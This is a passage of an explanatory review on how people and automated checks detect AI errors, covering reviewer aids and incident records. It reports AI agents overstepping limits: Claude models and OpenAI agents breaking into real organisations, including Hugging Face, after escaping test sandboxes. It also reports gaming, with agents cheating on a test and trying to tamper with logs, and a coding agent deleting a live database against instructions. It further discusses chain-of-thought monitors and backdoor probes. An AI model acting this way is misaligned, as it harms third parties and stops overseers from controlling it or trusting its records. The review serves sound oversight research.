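This evidence comes from only two papers, both bad. Without good papers for comparison, we can't calculate a false alarm rate for the human experts or for the AI reviewers, which might reject everything. The human reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, had answered the same questions in their own way, and were co-authors of the study. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that the reviewers may have been biased towards their own approach. GPT-5.6 Sol failed in similar ways when one task was repeated with it, so the agents' poor performance was probably not specific to one model.

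General experience may be less useful than knowledge of the particular problem. Panko cites a 1993 study in which people with more spreadsheet experience finished their inspections faster but found no more errors. Sometimes nobody has that knowledge. Manheim and Homewood argue that people can't meaningfully oversee AI-written changes to complex software in real time, because even the software's developers often don't understand what a change will do.

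### Aids for reviewers

Most companies can't have every piece of AI work reviewed by someone who has spent months on the same problem. They can try to make an ordinary reviewer's job easier, most obviously by showing the reviewer the system's reasoning.

Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, asked 50 people recruited in university classes to look for errors in solutions written by GPT-5. Each person reviewed six solutions, in six formats, to one problem in arithmetic, general knowledge or logic. The researchers had planted a miscalculation or a false premise in some of the solutions. Participants had to pick the faulty step or say that there was no error.

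| Format | Located the planted error | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 60.0% | 12.5% |
| Simple step-by-step reasoning | 95.5% | 7.7% |
| Reasoning chosen by majority vote among several attempts | 73.2% | 12.5% |
| Plan followed by solution | 57.1% | 19.2% |
| Series of smaller problems | 90.5% | 20.8% |
| General template applied to the problem | 52.2% | 17.4% |

Simple step-by-step reasoning gave the best results on both measures. More structure did not reliably help, although people liked it. The most popular format was a plan followed by a solution, which 26% preferred, but only 57% of the errors were located with it. At most 50 people judged each format, so the differences in false alarms may be due to only a few people.

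Lim and colleagues combine miscalculations and false premises in their main results, so we can't tell which kind of error the reasoning helped people find. The false premises contradicted either the problem or an earlier step. Unlike a reviewer with a single chain of thought, participants saw six solutions to the same problem, some of them correct, so they could have found an error just by noticing that two solutions disagreed.

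Showing people a model's reasoning can also make them too trusting. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) reports that people judged more answers to be correct when they saw the model's reasoning or an explanation written afterwards. False trust, the share of believed answers that were wrong, was very high when the explanation only supported the answer and lowest when it gave points for and against. Including arguments against an answer seems an easy safeguard against convincing errors, though the model has to be able to produce a good one.

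#### Model-written critiques

A critique changes the reviewer's task from finding errors to checking whether listed errors are real. For *To Err Is Human* (2025), a model flagged 316 possible errors in 60 published AI papers, and human researchers confirmed 263 of them (83%). A reviewer could reasonably investigate every item on such a list. But the model found only 60% of 90 errors planted to test how many it would miss. It did best on errors in mathematics and formulas (67%) and worst on wrong cross-references (54%).

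AI critiques also often miss omissions, where human reviewers most need help. In *Cross-Context Review* (2026), models found 40% to 50% of factual errors but only 13% to 20% of omissions. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI reviewers. The best reviewer found 71 errors, and all the reviewers together found 93. The seven they all missed were omissions. Combining critiques from several systems therefore catches more errors, but it would also combine their false alarms, which Litvak did not measure.

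Better instructions may fix part of this. In a study by Park and colleagues, models given a generic instruction to find errors caught 31% of missing steps. With a list of error types, they caught 79%, and the false alarm rate was still 20%. Telling them to look specifically for omissions raised detection to 90% but false alarms to 50%. A model given the list would probably complement a human reviewer well, since people caught only 39% of missing steps in the same study.

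These experiments all measure the quality of the critiques rather than the decisions of people who read them. A reviewer who trusts a critique may stop looking for errors it doesn't mention, which is another example of automation bias. Wen and colleagues noted in 2024 that most research on review aids, including critiques, debates between models and automatically written tests, had not evaluated them on subtle, misleading errors.

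Wen and colleagues tested another aid, a probe, which is a small program that checks a model's internal activity for signs of falsehood. Earlier researchers had found that a probe could almost perfectly identify bad code from a model deliberately trained to write it when it saw a certain trigger. Wen and colleagues' probe did little better than chance on the outputs that had misled their reviewers. An aid that detects planted deception may therefore fail on errors that arise in another way.

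#### Judging before seeing the answer

Automation bias should be weaker if reviewers commit to an answer before they see the AI's. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021, cited by Lim and colleagues) found that interfaces that force people to think before accepting an AI's advice can reduce overreliance on it. Similarly, the reviewers in the study by Kirgis and colleagues had already answered the research questions themselves, but the effect of doing so can't be separated from the effects of their expertise and their attachment to their own answers.

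Making a judgment before seeing the AI's work should help most with premise errors and omissions that the reviewer knows enough to notice. An administrator who lists the tables to delete before reading the agent's plan would leave out "orders_2" and then see it in the plan. One who first writes down the steps of a safe clean-up would notice that the agent had made no backup. But an administrator who also believes that every table with a number in its name holds test data would list "orders_2" too and miss the error.

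## Records of deployed systems: what was caught, by whom and when

Records of deployed agents include only the errors that somebody eventually noticed, so we can't tell from them how many a checker missed, as we can when researchers plant the errors. We can still ask who noticed each error, what alerted them and how long it took. These records are useful because nobody planted the errors, and some lasted for weeks or months, much longer than most experiments run.

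### Eight weeks of silent failures

*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) gives the most detailed record, which covers a small system, a personal assistant that Wu owns and operates. The assistant uses language models to run about 40 scheduled jobs, such as writing an evening digest, and sends the results to its user over WhatsApp and Discord. By June 2026 it had 4,286 automatic tests of its code and 827 further checks of how the system was set up and running.

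Between 9 April and 2 June, Wu recorded 22 silent failures, in which something went wrong while every automatic indicator showed a healthy system. Wu and an AI assistant wrote a postmortem tracing each one to its causes, and sorted the failures by how they had gone undetected.

| Class | What happens | Incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment quirk | Correct code meets software that behaves unexpectedly | 1 | A messaging app folded up messages longer than about 4,000 characters |
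| Wrong design assumption | The code relies on something that is false in real use | 4 | A program looked for a file in three wrong places and ran without it for five days |
| Swallowed or diluted error | An error message disappears or loses its cause on the way | 5 | 67 checks contained no code to run, so they passed for months |
| Fabrication | The system, usually through a language model, presents something false as a normal result | 4 | A digest announced a software release that had not happened |
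| Omitted step or blind instrument | Somebody skips a step, or a diagnostic tool fails unnoticed | 8 | A new job never ran because nobody had added it to the schedule |

Many of these failures began in ordinary software or with the people running it. The unscheduled job was a human lapse, since the last setup step relied on somebody's memory. But language models also contributed to failures outside the fabrication class. In one, the agent wrote notes in a file reserved for the system, and the user received no replies for 13 hours. One of the four fabrications came from a simple program, which presented leftover headings as a weekly review after a call to the language model failed.

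Another fabrication began with a single bad character. Every night, a job collected ideas from about 290 notes and asked a language model to find connections between them. A malformed character in some text from the web cut one of its requests short, so the server rejected the request with an error message. A logging function then wrote this message to the place where the next program expected to find ideas from the notes. The model that wrote the digest therefore received a list of error messages. It produced a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis", about the website where developers share AI models and data, and the system sent this to the user as a routine digest. (The real attack on Hugging Face came later, in July.)

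This is close to a premise error, because the model treated error messages as information about the world. Anyone who opened the stored text would have seen that it contained no ideas, but someone reading only the digest would have seen fluent prose on a believable subject. Wu doesn't say how the user recognised the story as false. The most important fix changed one symbol in the code so that error messages no longer went into the data.

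#### What the tests missed

Wu estimates that a person reading the output as an ordinary user found about 70% of the silent failures. They might notice that a digest looked shallow, or that yesterday's analysis had never arrived. Tests of the code found almost none. Wu notes that this is partly true by definition, since a failure caught by tests would never have become silent.

Wu also reviewed the first 15 incidents to see whether the system's other checks already in place could have caught them. Those checks would have fully caught none and given partial warning of two. Wu added new checks after each incident and judged that, in 13 of the 15 cases (87%), they now at least partly block the same kind of failure.

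Wu counted an incident only if all the automatic indicators had missed it, so the finding that the checks prevented none of the incidents has the same weakness as the result for the code tests. The reasons for the misses are more informative. In 12 of the 15 cases, no check covered that kind of problem because nobody had thought of it, which fits the prediction that an output check catches only what its author thought to test. The 87% figure comes from the people who wrote the new checks, but they tested each one by deliberately causing the fault it was meant to catch, which is how they found the 67 empty ones.

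Some of the failures are examples of a shared blind spot. The program that looked for its file in three wrong places passed all its tests for five days because the tests arranged the files according to the same wrong assumption. The failure that went undetected longest, for 60 days, had a similar cause. The operating system was blocking the backup program from using an external drive, and it also blocked the tools that Wu used to investigate. The tools returned nothing, and this was recorded as normal. The operating system's own log eventually showed the refusals.

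The person reading the output had facts that the tests lacked. The announced software release concerned the user's own project, so the user knew better than any model whether it had happened. The user would have been less able to judge a story about a crisis at another company. Wu later added a language model that reviews the previous day's output. It found real problems, including a fabrication, but it also wrongly reported that a text had been cut off.

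This evidence all comes from one system with an unusually attentive user, who set aside half an hour each week to read its output. Wu therefore doesn't expect the 70% figure to hold elsewhere. The AI assistant that helped build the system and write the postmortems also drafted the paper, and nobody independent classified the incidents.

### Right answers by the wrong method

Reading the output is less useful when a wrong method has produced a believable answer. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) describe such a case from their fieldwork for the research institute Data & Society. They observed a computational biology laboratory where scientists test how well coding agents, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, do ordinary research tasks.

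One task used video of fruit flies exposed to a light. The agent had to compare the flies' speed with the light on and off by averaging each fly's speed and then averaging across the group. It instead used a single fly to stand for all the others. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the agent's final numbers fell within the range that the scientists' automatic test accepted. The scientists found the error only when they reviewed the agent's steps.

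An output check missed this error because the answer happened to be right, but a review of the method caught it. The agent's plan was wrong, so this was a mistake rather than a slip. Passi and Singh's account doesn't show whether the agent believed that one fly was representative, which would make it a premise error, or knew that it was skipping a step it had been told to take. The same shortcut would probably have failed the output check on another set of flies.

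Auditing the steps afterwards takes a lot of reading. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five cooperating agents answered one question about the birthplaces of American presidents. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and checking how they reached the answer would have meant reading 7,230 words.

#### A plausible plot

Under the heading of live monitoring, Passi and Singh describe a plot that lets a scientist quickly judge whether an analysis still makes sense. The team didn't watch its agents continuously. In one task, the agent had to label when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was swinging forward. A walking fly's left and right legs alternate, so the line for one leg should rise as the other falls. If it doesn't, the agent has probably plotted the wrong data.

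The lead researcher, Ryo, described an error that this plot would not reveal. Python numbers items from zero and MATLAB numbers them from one, so an agent that moves data between them can shift every label by one frame of the video. The code runs without errors and the plot looks reasonable, but each label is attached to the wrong frame. Somebody could find the shift by labelling a few steps by hand, but they would first have to suspect it.

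#### Writing the method down first

Users can also try to prevent errors by giving the agent better instructions, which Passi and Singh call steering. The team disagreed about how much of the method to include. With a short prompt, the agent had to fill in the method itself, and its wrong assumptions were easier to see. Rachel, who supervised the project, worried that a long prompt could "smuggle a solution", since the scientists might do the hard part of the task for the agent.

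That worry matters mainly for a test of ability. A laboratory that wants a correct analysis would benefit from writing the method down, because every checker could then compare the analysis against it. If the prompt says to average each fly's speed first, using one fly contradicts an explicit instruction, and a monitor that can read the agent's code has a chance of catching it. But scientists take many steps for granted, and Passi and Singh argue that a user who had to spell them all out would lose the benefit of delegating the work.

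These cases don't include detection rates, and the people in them were experts looking for faults. An ordinary user might never have opened the record if the result passed its test. Passi and Singh add that a more reliable agent can be harder to supervise, because people stop expecting errors and so develop automation bias.

### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

The scientists in the laboratory could recognise a wrong method because they knew the right one. Anthropic had a harder problem in 2026, when its staff and its models were both wrong about the same fact.

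Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six test runs in which Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations. In each test, the model's task was to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of information. The prompt told the model that it was in a simulation and had no internet access, but the machines were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that supplied the test environments.

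The earliest incidents dated from April, and nobody at either company noticed them for about three months. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped from a test. Anthropic began to review its records on 23 July, stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day, and had identified all three incidents by the next day. It then contacted the organisations, and the two it could reach had not detected the intrusions.

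In one incident, a model uploaded malicious software to a public library of Python programs, and the library's automatic security system removed it after about an hour. By then, 15 real systems had run it. The removal protected other systems, but it didn't lead anyone at Anthropic to the test that had produced the software.

#### What the models and the staff believed

Staff at Anthropic and Irregular mistakenly believed that the machines were cut off from the internet, and the models got the same belief from the prompt.

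Only the models held the false belief about scope. They had been told that they couldn't reach the internet, so they concluded that any system they could reach must be part of the exercise. The staff had no reason to consider whether real companies were in scope, because they didn't know that a model could reach one. The prompt didn't contradict the models' conclusion, since it set no limits on where to look. A monitor that compared the models' actions with the prompt would have been using a reference that contained the original error.

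But the records also contained evidence against the model's false belief that it was in a simulation. Early in its run, the model, called Mythos 5, wrote that publishing the software would be "NOT okay" if this was the real internet. It then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers showed the year as 2026. Sathyanathan and colleagues also found models that expressed doubt about a false claim and then argued themselves into believing it. A monitor that flagged the doubt could have prompted a person to check, and a log of the network traffic would have shown connections to outside systems.

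The errors went unnoticed partly because of a shared false belief and partly because nobody at the time was reading the text that contradicted it. The tests ran without the monitoring that Anthropic applies to its public models, and Anthropic says that watching the records during the tests would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs to find these six. A monitor that caught all six but wrongly flagged 0.1% of the other runs would have raised about 141 false alarms.

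#### Premise errors that may have become deliberate

The incidents began the same way, but they don't all belong to one category. An unnamed research model attacked a real company that it believed was simulated, then stopped when it found evidence that the company was real. Mythos 5 never stopped believing it was in a simulation. Both look like premise errors, although Anthropic thinks Mythos 5 should not have gone as far as it did, whatever it believed.

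The other model, Opus 4.7, attacked one company in four runs. In all four, it eventually recognised in its reasoning that the company was real, and carried on. In two, it argued that the real company must be part of the exercise, which is still a false premise. Anthropic later gives this as the explanation for every run that continued, but its detailed account describes such reasoning in only two. The other two might have been deliberate deviations, but the published account isn't detailed enough to tell.

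Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values. That may be right, but Anthropic is judging its own models. When it published its account, it was still arranging a review by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

Anthropic's staff did not notice the intrusions until they looked for them. People at OpenAI noticed signs of trouble several times before the attack that prompted Anthropic's review.

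OpenAI's agents were also taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. They were supposed to work separately in a sealed environment, but they used an internal software service as a message board, found ways onto the internet, and broke into Hugging Face to look for solutions to the test. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that about 1,200 agents were involved.

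The technical report that OpenAI published in August sets out what its staff noticed and how they responded.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July alert did not know about the board or understand its importance |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged unusual network activity, and staff traced it to the test and the message board | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
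| 5 July | An alert followed the failure of the overloaded service, and staff found that agents had gained administrator access | Staff took the service offline and repaired it; testing resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual use of internal accounts | Staff stopped the tests and connected them with Hugging Face the next day |

Hugging Face reacted faster once the agents reached it. The agents entered its live systems on 11 July, and the company cut them off on 13 July, according to a summary of Hugging Face's timeline on Dubach's personal website. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

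Neither company could identify the source from its own records. Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions, but Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) notes that the company didn't know which model was behind them. OpenAI had the agents' files and found Hugging Face login details in them on 20 July, nine days after the agents entered Hugging Face's systems and about eight weeks after an OpenAI team first saw the message board. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those login details during its own response.

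#### Noticed but not stopped

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. In the terms Sasou and Reason used for human teams, several of these errors were noticed but not handled at the next stage. What the team saw in May didn't reach the right people, and in June the right people knew but let the test continue.

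Automatic checks of the agents' actions had raised alarms on 27 June and 5 July, so better detection alone might not have prevented the attack. Staff had to decide what each alarm meant, and the June alarm may have looked harmless because unusual network activity is less surprising during a hacking test. The July repair fixed the weakness that staff had found but did not address the agents' tendency to look for others.

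Nobody was monitoring the agents' reasoning. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the company's chain-of-thought monitors did not run on these tests, and that its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. The second claim is believable because some agents wrote openly about what they were doing. One noted that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" and continued anyway.

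But OpenAI made this claim after investigating the incident and did not give a false alarm rate. An alert would also have helped only if staff had acted on it, and they failed to act on one in June. OpenAI has since told staff to pause an activity after the most severe alerts unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Even so, monitors may get less warning from later models such as GPT-6 Astra, which puts less incriminating information in its reasoning.

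#### Several kinds of error at once

The agent that called the attack unauthorised and continued was deviating deliberately. Another agent hesitated because its instructions didn't cover attacking the real Hugging Face. When a different agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, the hesitant agent treated this as permission. Its reasoning then rested on a false premise, since no other agent could authorise an attack. Some agents refused to take part.

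The deliberate deviations also involved a mistake. Most of the agents had already obtained the answer they needed by cheating, but they continued the attack because they believed the test's scoring program would also check how they had found it. OpenAI's version of the program did not check this, so the rest of the attack could not improve their scores. Reason called this combination a misvention.

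An outside investigation gives limited support to OpenAI's account. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI on behalf of METR for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Greenblatt came from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, so the account of the warnings in May and June comes from OpenAI alone. Greenblatt says that the agents tried to tamper with logs, which is a reason to keep logs where an agent can't change them.

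### What public records leave out

Companies publish long investigations of only a few incidents. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) covers 695 cases from two public databases of AI incidents. It defines agents broadly, including chatbots, and sorts the cases into 12 kinds of failure between people and agents. A case could belong to more than one kind.

The category "failure goes undetected" covers 152 cases (22%) in which nobody noticed the error before it affected other people or later actions. Somebody detected each error eventually, or it would not be in a database. In one case, the consulting firm Deloitte gave an Australian government department an A$440,000 report with invented references and a made-up quotation from a court judgment. An academic outside the firm noticed after the report was published. In another, a coding agent reversed a security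 rule, so that it blocked the people it should have admitted and admitted those it should have blocked. More than 170 applications went into use with this fault.

Of the 152 cases, 114 involved low-autonomy systems, where a person takes part at each step. These made up 25% of all low-autonomy cases, compared with 16% for agents that worked more independently. Wang, Xiao and colleagues draw no conclusions from such differences, because their counts describe what people reported. The gap therefore does not show that people notice the errors of independent agents sooner. An invented reference in a published report is also easier for an outsider to find than an error buried in an agent's work.

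Other cases also show that noticing an error may not be enough to stop it. In 60 cases, people could see the failure but had no real chance to stop it before it took effect. One coding agent deleted a company's live database and its backups in about nine seconds. In 42 cases, somebody tried to intervene and failed. A director at Meta watched an agent delete her email and could not stop it from her phone. By the time she reached her computer, it had irreversibly deleted more than 200 messages.

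Public reports seldom show whether an error was honest. In 2025, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a live database although its user had told it not to change anything. The agent later wrote that it had acted "without permission". This looks like a deliberate deviation, but its later admission doesn't show whether its reasoning took the instruction into account when it acted. Wang, Xiao and colleagues avoided this problem by classifying only what people could observe, so their counts can't show whether premise errors or deliberate deviations go unnoticed more often.

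#### Errors missing from both ends

Incident records leave out errors that nobody ever notices. They also leave out errors that checks catch immediately, because there is nothing to report. Alexander found this second gap in pilots' reports, which left out slips that the crew corrected within seconds.

Suppose a company's agents make 1,000 slips and 100 premise errors in a year. The checks catch 950 of the slips at once, and the other 50 do visible damage. The checks catch 10 of the premise errors at once, 30 do visible damage, and nobody ever notices the other 60. The company's incident record will contain only the 50 slips and 30 premise errors that did visible damage. Nobody could work out from this record that the checks caught 95% of the slips but only 10% of the premise errors. The record would be the same if the checks had caught 70 of the premise errors and none had gone unnoticed.

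The times to discovery are biased too. The longest that a failure in Wu's study went undiscovered was 60 days, but the study could not include failures that were still undiscovered when it ended, so the true average may be longer. Errors that were never made public are also missing, and even published ones are easy to overlook. Wang, Xiao and colleagues checked a sample of 280 database entries that their search had not selected and found that 23 belonged in their study. If the sample is typical, the search missed about 230.

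Better reports would remove some of this bias. Wu proposes that every incident report should record how long the failure went unnoticed and who noticed it. To estimate a detection rate, though, a company would also have to examine runs that raised no alarm, preferably a random sample, with reviewers who can check the facts themselves. Anthropic's review of its past tests came close, because it covered runs that nobody had complained about. But it looked only for unauthorised internet access, so it might have missed an agent that stayed inside its test and got the answer wrong.
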